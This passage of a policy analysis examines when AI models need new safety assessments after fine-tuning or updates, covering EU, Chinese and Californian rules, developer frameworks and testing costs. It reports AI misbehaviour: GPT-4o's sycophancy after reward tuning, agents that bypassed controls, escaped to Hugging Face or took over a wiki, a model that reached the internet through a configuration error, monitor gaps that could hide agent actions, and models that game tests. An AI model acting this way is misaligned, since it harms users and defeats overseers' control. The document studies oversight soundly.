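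The second condition works best for capabilities. A fine-tune could weaken refusals while leaving every capability score unchanged, and then only the third condition would stop the company from reusing the assessment. The third condition concerns known differences, so a company that hasn't retested refusals has less to disclose. Small benchmarks can also miss a real difference, as small refusal tests do.

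"Materially" leaves room for judgement, as "substantially modified" does in California. Unlike California's authorities, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and order a provider to take it off the market. Companies that don't sign the Code have to show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information, including about modifications made throughout the model's life cycle.

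### High-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. A system counts as high-risk if it is intended for certain uses in areas such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

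In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, explains how the Act treats later changes to a system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. An outside company that makes such a change becomes the provider.

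This definition does not depend on compute. A recruitment firm could spend $60 fine-tuning a high-risk hiring tool and need a new conformity assessment because the tool now treats some groups of applicants differently. The health company had no duty under the rules for models, although its run on a general-purpose model was far larger. Even an update that leaves a model legally "the same model" could substantially modify a hiring tool built on it.

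CERRE uses a hiring tool to show how hard it is to tell whether a change is substantial. In the example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then starts using it to judge current employees for promotion, adds internal performance data and introduces video analysis. If none of this was foreseen in the first assessment, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system each year on new applications of the same kind, lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or uses the system for all its jobs. Each of these changes could affect the risk, even though lowering the score involves no training.

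The main exception covers changes determined in advance. When a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider anticipated, assessed and documented at the start don't count as substantial if they stay within the limits the provider set. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose to do a broader first assessment, which takes more work but allows more later updates without another assessment.

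Under EU product guidance, a manufacturer doing a new conformity assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. For a fine-tuned system, it is hard to know which aspects those are, because training on one subject often changes behaviour on another.

Assessing each system separately can also miss problems that an update to one system causes in others. In another CERRE example, a hospital system estimates the risk of surgery, and two other systems use its score to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set alarm levels after the operation. The provider improves the first system's accuracy for elderly patients under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive scores unlike those they were tested on, and they could perform worse even though nobody has modified them.

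CERRE wants regulators to keep routine updates outside the rule so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their products. As a possible backstop, it suggests that providers periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This would take some extra work, but it would address the accumulation of changes, which the one-third rule doesn't account for. CERRE's report had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

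None of these high-risk duties applies yet. When CERRE published its report in June 2026, the EU had agreed to postpone them but hadn't formally adopted the change. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review, and moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

CERRE also notes that the rule doesn't fit general-purpose AI systems well. A general-purpose chatbot has no conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, so there is nothing to compare a modified version with. If a company turns the chatbot into a hiring tool, the new purpose triggers a first conformity assessment, even if the weights are unchanged.

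### China's rule on important updates

Chinese rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) to support the process of filing such services with the authorities. A provider that files must assess its service's safety and submit a report. If the provider builds on another company's foundation model, that model must also be on file with the authorities.

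The clause on updates requires providers to have a safety management strategy for model updates and upgrades, and to set up a mechanism for repeating their own safety assessment after important ones. The duty to reassess has no compute threshold. It applies after the update, whereas the EU's Code requires the assessment before a deliberately changed model reaches the market.

TC260 defines terms such as "foundation model" and "training data" but not "important", so the provider has to decide, at least initially, whether an update is important. Replacing the foundation model or fine-tuning that noticeably changed the service's answers would presumably count. A monthly retrain on customer questions is harder to classify, and two companies could treat the same update differently without clearly breaking the rule.

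Providers also test for different things than they would under the European and American rules. The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, copyright infringement, disclosure of personal information and banned political content. Under the standard, providers should also watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but the main measure is the share of sampled answers that contain none of the 31 risks. A model could therefore score well in a repeat assessment even if fine-tuning had made it better at breaking into computers.

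A national standard followed, taking effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) requires providers to treat the safety of a model's answers as a main measure of quality during training. For example, it suggests keeping a bank of risky test questions and testing the model again after "optimization, updating, or upgrading". This wording covers small changes as well as important ones, but the standard offers retesting only as an example of what a provider may do and doesn't require it after every fine-tune.

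The standard also requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of the listed risks. If a model gives 10 bad answers in 1,000 before fine-tuning and 90 afterwards, it still passes with 91%, although bad answers have become nine times as common. A provider could retest after every update, pass each time and still miss the increase unless it compared the new result with the old one. According to an introductory note to the English translation, the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

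## How do developers decide when to retest their own updates?

Developers now mostly use their own judgement, though their early policies set numerical triggers, such as a fourfold increase in compute or three months of accumulated fine-tuning. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it considers a new model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. OpenAI updates its risk report when it believes a change has undermined the old one.

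### The early triggers

The first policies measured growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. The policies set these intervals between tests:

| Policy | Growth in effective compute | Accumulated fine-tuning |
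|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, draft of December 2023 | 2 times | – |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months |

Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, OpenAI's rule would have required six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Ordinary fine-tuning would almost never have triggered a test under these rules, because it adds less than a millionth to a large model's compute. That is presumably why two of the companies also required tests after a set number of months. But six months of either light adjustments or intensive reinforcement learning would have triggered the same test.

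Anthropic's first policy also included a safety margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If tests showed that a model would need six times its effective compute to become dangerous, then at the next test, after fourfold growth, it would still need a further 1.5-fold increase.

In practice, Anthropic couldn't measure the buffer with confidence. In October 2024, it acknowledged that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish the buffer's size, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out the model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline.

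Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. This reason is plausible, but Anthropic was judging its own lapse and responded by loosening the rule.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that developers typically planned tests during training and both before and after deployment. All three developers said only that they intended to explore oversight, for example by outside bodies or their own boards.

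### Anthropic's current rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The rewrite took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic had revised it four more times by July. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no trigger based on compute or accumulated fine-tuning.

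Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all the models that are publicly available on a chosen date, plus some that only its own staff use. There is no new Risk Report for each release, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis in two cases:

1. It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
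2. It determines that an internal model could pose risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The first rule handles gradual change better than SB 53, which does not specify the basis of comparison. Anthropic has to compare a new model with the ones it has publicly analysed, so the gains from several small updates without an analysis would eventually count as one large gain.

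An update that falls below the trigger can be in use for months before a Risk Report covers it. Each report covers models as of a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication, so a report published on 1 July might leave out a model released on 2 June. If the next report appeared six months later, on 1 January, the model would have been in use for 213 days.

The first rule also covers only gains in capability, so a fine-tune that weakened refusals without making the model more capable wouldn't trigger it. Anthropic does promise to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report or to report the differences, generally in the next report.

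Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A report needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. At least 200 employees see each report in full, and they can report violations anonymously.

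Outsiders can see whether a Risk Report appeared on time, and they can test a released model to judge whether it is much more capable than its predecessor. They have much less evidence about an internal model, because only Anthropic knows what it can do.

### OpenAI's current rule

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its compliance document for both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. When OpenAI announced it in May 2026, the company said its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

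For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI closely follows the Code's rules on updating its report. It promises to do a new risk assessment and then update the report if something such as further training has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the risks.

OpenAI checks its most capable models every six months, but sees no need to update a model's assessment if its capabilities haven't materially changed. This exception depends only on capabilities, so it could apply to a model whose refusals had weakened. OpenAI would then have to notice the weakening some other way and conclude that it undermined the old assessment.

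OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These tests could reveal such a change, and the results help OpenAI decide whether to add safeguards or update the report. The wording doesn't commit OpenAI to testing after every update.

In a more cautious part of the framework, OpenAI treats the best performance from a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and methods may bring out more later. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If those conditions are specific, they could trigger retesting, even for changes that involve no training.

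OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group helps assess whether a deployment is safe, and board committees oversee the process. The company "may" consult outside experts.

### What counts as "substantially modified"?

SB 53 leaves it to large developers to define "substantially modified", but OpenAI's framework doesn't define it. The closest thing in the framework is a rule on further training, which OpenAI applies only to models covered by EU law. The light tests aren't limited to those models, but OpenAI doesn't say what score or amount of training would lead to a new report.

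An outsider who suspected that OpenAI should have reported an update would have little to judge it against. Whether the framework satisfies California's requirement is a legal question, but the framework leaves the public almost as unsure as the law does about which updates should be reported.

Anthropic published its legal compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and keeps it separate from its voluntary policy. The phrase "significantly more capable" comes from the voluntary policy, so readers can't assume it defines "substantially modified" under California law. When Anthropic announced the compliance document, it also called for a federal law under which developers would update their published test results if models were "substantially modified", but its summary of that proposal doesn't define the phrase. One early reader complained that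 the compliance document was hard to download or copy, which makes it slightly harder to compare its wording with another company's.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a developer's checks on its own update involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

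OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, the company fine-tuned the model on good example responses, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. An update often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

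The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

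At that time, OpenAI checked its updates in several ways:

- automated tests of maths, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judged how the model behaved, which they called "vibe checks"
- safety tests that could block a launch, mostly about direct harm by malicious users
- a trial in which a small number of users received the new version

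OpenAI also ran tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, on models that might be at the frontier. It tested for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) too, but used those results mainly to track overall progress.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it.

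OpenAI then released the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The trial was weak evidence against the testers' concerns. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, it saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

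OpenAI first explained on 29 April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The statement is quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum. The longer account followed on 2 May.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect and user trials went well. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update because it expected a fairly subtle change, but it concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch."

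This case is better evidence against relying on the developer's own sense of which updates are minor than it is for compulsory repeat testing. OpenAI did test the update, and repeating the tests it had used for earlier versions would have missed the problem again. A test for sycophancy might have helped, or a rule that gave the testers' doubts more weight.

More than a year later, OpenAI again found failures through use that its existing pre-release tests had missed, this time before a public release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. After the model failed in new ways, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

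### New tests for point releases

A small change in a version number can still call for new safety work. In February 2026, after updating Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that the new model might sabotage its users or developers. Its policy at the time required such an analysis once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but it found this increasingly hard to establish and its assessments more subjective than it wanted.

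When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Outsiders therefore had a fixed model to compare new ones with. Anthropic also didn't have to settle the harder question of whether a model had crossed a threshold before doing more work.

Anthropic publishes a system card (a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) or an addendum with each new model family. In its Risk Reports, it expects to analyse similar models as a group if it can justify the grouping. Grouping avoids repetition when two versions differ only slightly, but similar capability scores alone would not justify grouping them.

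Under the EU Code, OpenAI can carry over conclusions from an earlier model to one that is "similarly safe or safer." OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also delayed a point release, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### When a training run has no clear end point

All these rules assume there is an updated model to test. In a long reinforcement-learning run, the weights change at every step, and developers periodically save copies called checkpoints. A six-week run with a checkpoint every two hours would produce 504 slightly different models. METR's example protocol takes about a month, so testers could complete it only once during the run.

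Treating each checkpoint as a separate modification would be wasteful, but waiting until the final one to retest could be dangerous because a model that can use tools may do harm while it is still in training. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had bypassed internal controls during training and coordinated actions in a cyber incident involving Hugging Face.

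OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident, along with early evidence of its Astra model's hacking ability, as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and did smaller runs first to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI therefore did part of the assessment before the modification.

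During training, OpenAI uses software that examines the model's internal activity at every token it generates. If something looks suspicious, automated investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to evade safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security limits, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the concern surfaces.

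In August, monitoring applied to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. It adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which is substantial, but it covers every checkpoint without a separate assessment of each one.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for systems they want to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case for training is harder to make because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue that the whole run will stay safe, including checkpoints nobody has tested.

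Such an argument could combine evidence from smaller runs with tests of containment and monitoring. It would also need conditions for stopping, such as an attempt to reach the internet or a faster gain in hacking ability than predicted from the smaller runs. A developer could then continue training without a new assessment as long as none of those conditions was met.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments.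 As a model gets wider access, its good behaviour and the controls around it matter more.

The stages give OpenAI fixed points for review, however many checkpoints a run produces. They help less with a released model that receives a little more training every week, because someone still has to decide how much more training should trigger another review.

A safety case is also only as reliable as the safeguards it cites. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A safety case that relied on complete monitoring would have been wrong. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers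 had not verified the fixes.

### Should developers make the decision?

One argument for letting developers decide when to retest is that they know what data and rewards they used, can test unfinished versions and can compare any two checkpoints. An outside authority would learn most of this later, from the developer. A developer that runs its own service can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions within two days of completing the release.

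Discretion also lets a company respond to dangers that a rule might not cover. OpenAI went beyond retesting in August, when it stopped training and rebuilt the training environment. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. A law that listed the tests for each type of update could easily have missed both problems.

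But the people who decide whether an update needs more tests work for a company that wants to release it. The GPT-4o decision shows how this can go wrong without any bad faith. The company had favourable numbers supporting release and, against it, a few experts' sense that something was off. Each further day of testing would have visibly delayed the release, and the benefit would have been hard to demonstrate unless the tests found something.

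Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic cites it as a reason for no longer committing to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic may be right, but its reasoning also suggests that developers will loosen voluntary triggers when they become burdensome.

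Outsiders have trouble checking these decisions because companies choose much of what they disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI began regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. According to The Standard, the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after third parties reported them. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A developer could use the same reasoning to decide that an update is too similar to the last one to need a new report.

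Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments legally require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators, and disclose results and incidents on an ongoing basis. Developers could still decide which updates to retest first, but they would have to account for those decisions to someone outside the company.

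## Is a new assessment after every modification proportionate or unworkable?

A full expert assessment after every fine-tune would be unworkable because each assessment costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and too few people can do one. A short automated test after every modification of a covered model is much more realistic, since it costs between tens and thousands of dollars. Whether anything more is worth paying for depends mainly on what share of fine-tunes are dangerous, which is unknown.

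### What assessments cost

Testing whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests is cheap. Suppose testers send it 1,140 harmful prompts, enough for a good chance of detecting a two-percentage-point drop in the refusal rate, and it writes a 500-token reply to each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a price of $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, the replies cost about $43. Grading adds to the cost, and a model that reasons at length before answering might cost ten times as much. The developer needs to generate the original model's replies only once and can reuse them for every comparison.

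Capability tests cost more, especially when the model works as an agent and takes many steps on each task. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. That paid for one run of each test, but agents' results vary between runs. On one benchmark, performance could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when testers required consistent success over eight runs. Running every test eight times would raise the cost to about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model.

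| Assessment | Approximate cost | Who does it, and how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal test with 1,140 prompts (calculated above) | $43 | Automated |
| One run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants | $8 to $2,829 | Automated |
| Nine agent benchmarks, one run each | $4,400 | Automated |
| One run of PaperBench, in which a model reproduces 20 research papers | $9,500 | Automated |
| Nine agent benchmarks, eight runs each | $36,000 | Automated |
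| Outside assessment with limited access | $300,000 to $600,000 | Experts, several weeks to a few months |
| Deeper outside assessment | $1 million or more | Experts, several months |
| Continuous outside assessment | Several million dollars a year | Experts, permanently |

The last three rows are estimates from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which attaches "very high uncertainty" to them. At the cheapest of these levels, evaluators mostly trust the company's statements and can miss abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out. A later fine-tune might reveal those abilities. METR's example protocol, which includes serious elicitation, takes about a month and costs a few million dollars.

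The automated benchmarks in the table measure general skills such as programming and research, but tests of dangerous abilities can be expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments for it. A developer could spread that cost over many repeat tests, but only until someone published or fixed the flaws.

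Other work depends on people's time, so more computing doesn't speed it up much. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model. In a human-uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with the model or with only ordinary resources, then compare their results. Some invented figures give an idea of the scale. Ten specialists working for two weeks at $150 an hour cost $120,000. If 20% of novices succeed at a task without the model and 40% with it, a trial needs about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying the 160 participants $30 an hour for four weeks costs $768,000, before laboratory or staff costs. A developer that updates its model monthly would release a new version by the time the trial ended.

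A full assessment under the EU's Code of Practice normally includes independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own work, so it would probably cost at least as much as the cheapest outside assessment in the table.

Costs may fall for old tests but rise for new ones. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, but predicts that running a model with any given capability will soon become much cheaper. Researchers can also shorten tests. For benchmarks of simple questions, they have cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction so far is a factor of about 3.5. But detecting a small drop in one model's refusals is harder than ranking different models, and can still take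 a thousand prompts.

### When an assessment pays for itself

At $500,000 each, assessing 10,000 fine-tunes would cost $5 billion. The cost per assessment comes from a published estimate, but the number of fine-tunes is only illustrative. It is a plausible number for a popular service. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). Many of those customers probably never fine-tuned anything.

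Suppose that a dangerous fine-tune would cause $1 billion of harm, and that an assessment has a 50% chance of averting it. If C is the cost of an assessment, a the chance that it averts the harm and H the harm, assessments pay for themselves when the share of fine-tunes that are dangerous is above

C / (a × H) = 500,000 / (0.5 × 1,000,000,000) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The table shows how much the result depends on the true share.

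| Share that are dangerous | Number in 10,000 | Expected harm averted | Cost of assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.1% | 10 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.01% | 1 | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | $50 million | $5 billion |

The assessments avert harm worth ten times their cost if the share is 1%, but only a hundredth of their cost if it is 0.001%.

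The record so far doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. If something has not happened in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. If 300,000 derivatives without a known catastrophe count as such cases, the dangerous share is below about 0.001%, and nearly all the money spent on full assessments would be wasted. But most derivatives come from models too weak to cause a catastrophe. If only 3,000 started from a capable enough model, the limit rises to 0.1%, the break-even share. With fewer than 3,000, full assessments could be worth their cost even if none of those derivatives had caused a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues also call verifiable cases of concrete harm by modifiers "surprisingly scarce", but suggest that this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

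The calculation favors repeat assessments in several ways. It assumes that every dangerous fine-tune would cause the harm. If only one in a hundred would, the break-even share rises from 0.1% to 10%. It also ignores earlier testing. If the original developer has already tested a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests and found a wide safety margin, a repeat assessment has less to catch. Finally, it leaves out false alarms. If assessors wrongly flag 5% of harmless fine-tunes and one fine-tune in a thousand is dangerous, they flag about 100 harmless ones for every dangerous one they catch.

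On the other hand, a test doesn't have to cost $500,000. Suppose an automated one costs $5,000 and has only a 10% chance of averting the harm. It is a fifth as effective as the expert assessment but costs a hundredth as much, so it breaks even when one fine-tune in 20,000 is dangerous, a rate twenty times lower than the expert assessment needs. Testing all 10,000 fine-tunes would cost $50 million. The 10% is a guess, though, and the true figure might be close to zero for a harm that takes expertise to recognise.

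### The case for repeating it every time

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, legal scholar Hacker and operations management professor Holweg describe three options for the EU. Under one, regulators would treat each fine-tune as a potentially substantial modification unless comprehensive tests showed that the model's risks were materially unchanged. Hacker and Holweg consider this a principled response to the unpredictable effects of fine-tuning, but prefer a lighter rule because many modifiers lack the skill or resources for so much testing.

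The main argument for the rule is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which fine-tunes are safe. Fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened models' refusals, and narrow training has changed their behaviour on unrelated subjects. Any exemption for minor changes therefore needs a way to recognise a minor change without testing the result. The amount of computing used is a poor guide, and Hacker and Holweg call it "technically incorrect" to assume that fine-tuning on little data is insubstantial. This is a convincing reason to run some test after every modification, but a less convincing reason to require a full assessment, because many of the surprises so far showed up in simple tests of refusals and behaviour.

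Modifiers also have little reason to look for problems. A company that tunes a model on insurance claims checks whether it handles claims better. Testing for anything else costs money, and a bad result would force the company to delay its product or release it knowing about the problem. If the model helps a stranger commit a crime, most of the harm falls on other people. The risk of being sued gives modifiers some reason to be careful, and Hacker and Holweg argue that companies that substantially modify a model can be liable for the defects they introduce. But a start-up with $5 million can't pay for a billion dollars of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters that the frontier laws address.

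Finally, an outdated assessment can be worse than none if people rely on it. A hospital might choose a model because its developer published good safety results, without knowing that the version it uses has had three rounds of further training. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse automatically when an important one changes. That would remove the false assurance, and withdrawing a claim costs much less than testing it again. But the hospital would then have a model without a valid assessment, and would have to stop using it, pay for new tests or accept the risk.

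### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is the volume of assessments. A law firm that spends $60 on fine-tuning can't sensibly spend $500,000, over 8,000 times as much, on assessing the result. The topics in the industry's own guidance, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), include methods for identifying which training runs warrant more extensive evaluation, which implies some selection. Supporters of repeat testing can reply that most fine-tunes start from models too small to fall under a covered-model law, and that developers could automate much of the testing for the rest. Sharing results would also save money, because developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping tests when nobody publishes the full outputs. But sharing helps most with original models, because a private fine-tune has no earlier results to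 share.

A second group of critics worries about small firms and researchers. Williams and colleagues note that regulation can burden smaller actors disproportionately. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports a related complaint from the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who said SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development". The reply is that a fine-tune's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it, since a small firm can remove a model's refusals as easily as a large one. Exempting small firms from testing therefore makes sense only if someone else does the testing or the model is too weak to be dangerous.

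Evaluators are scarce as well. If each of 10,000 assessments took five people four weeks, more than 4,000 people would have to work on them full-time for a year. Evaluators already struggle to test new models. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks before a release, and researchers often share a single connection to the model with strict limits on its use. Experts would have less time for frontier models if they also had to assess an insurance company's fine-tune. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Experts who agree with him have even more reason not to spend time on routine updates.

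A legal requirement would create demand, so more companies would offer assessments. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly, but they fear that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Requiring thousands of assessments at once would make that more likely.

Repeat assessments could also delay safety fixes. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI changed its system prompt within days. If that change had first required a three-week assessment, people would have kept using the sycophantic version until it was finished. A rule could let developers make an urgent fix immediately and test it afterwards, and could exempt a return to a version that has already passed. But someone would have to stop developers from calling every update a fix, since even the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was meant as an improvement.

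Another objection is that the tests aren't good enough to justify the effort. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. An agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service benchmark. These flaws are a good reason to improve the tests, but they affect the first assessment just as much, so they can't justify relying on an old result. They also weaken the point about false assurance, because a repeat assessment with a bad test gives false assurance too.

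Testing can itself be dangerous. According to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. More hacking tests would create more chances for such an escape unless developers isolated the models better. This risk hardly applies to tests in which developers only send harmful requests and read the replies, which is another reason to use simple tests for routine updates.

The last objection is that a criminal who strips out a model's refusals won't submit it for assessment. This changes the break-even calculation, because only people who obey the rule pay for assessments. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tunes are dangerous, but 8 of those 10 belong to people who ignore the rule, the dangerous share of the fine-tunes that are assessed is about 0.02%, a fifth of the break-even figure. The best reply is that repeat tests are meant to catch accidents. Most companies that weaken a model's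 safeguards by mistake would want to know, and the experiments with harmless data suggest that such mistakes are common. But accidental damage may be less likely to lead to a billion-dollar harm, since someone still has to find and exploit the weakness.

### Who should run the tests?

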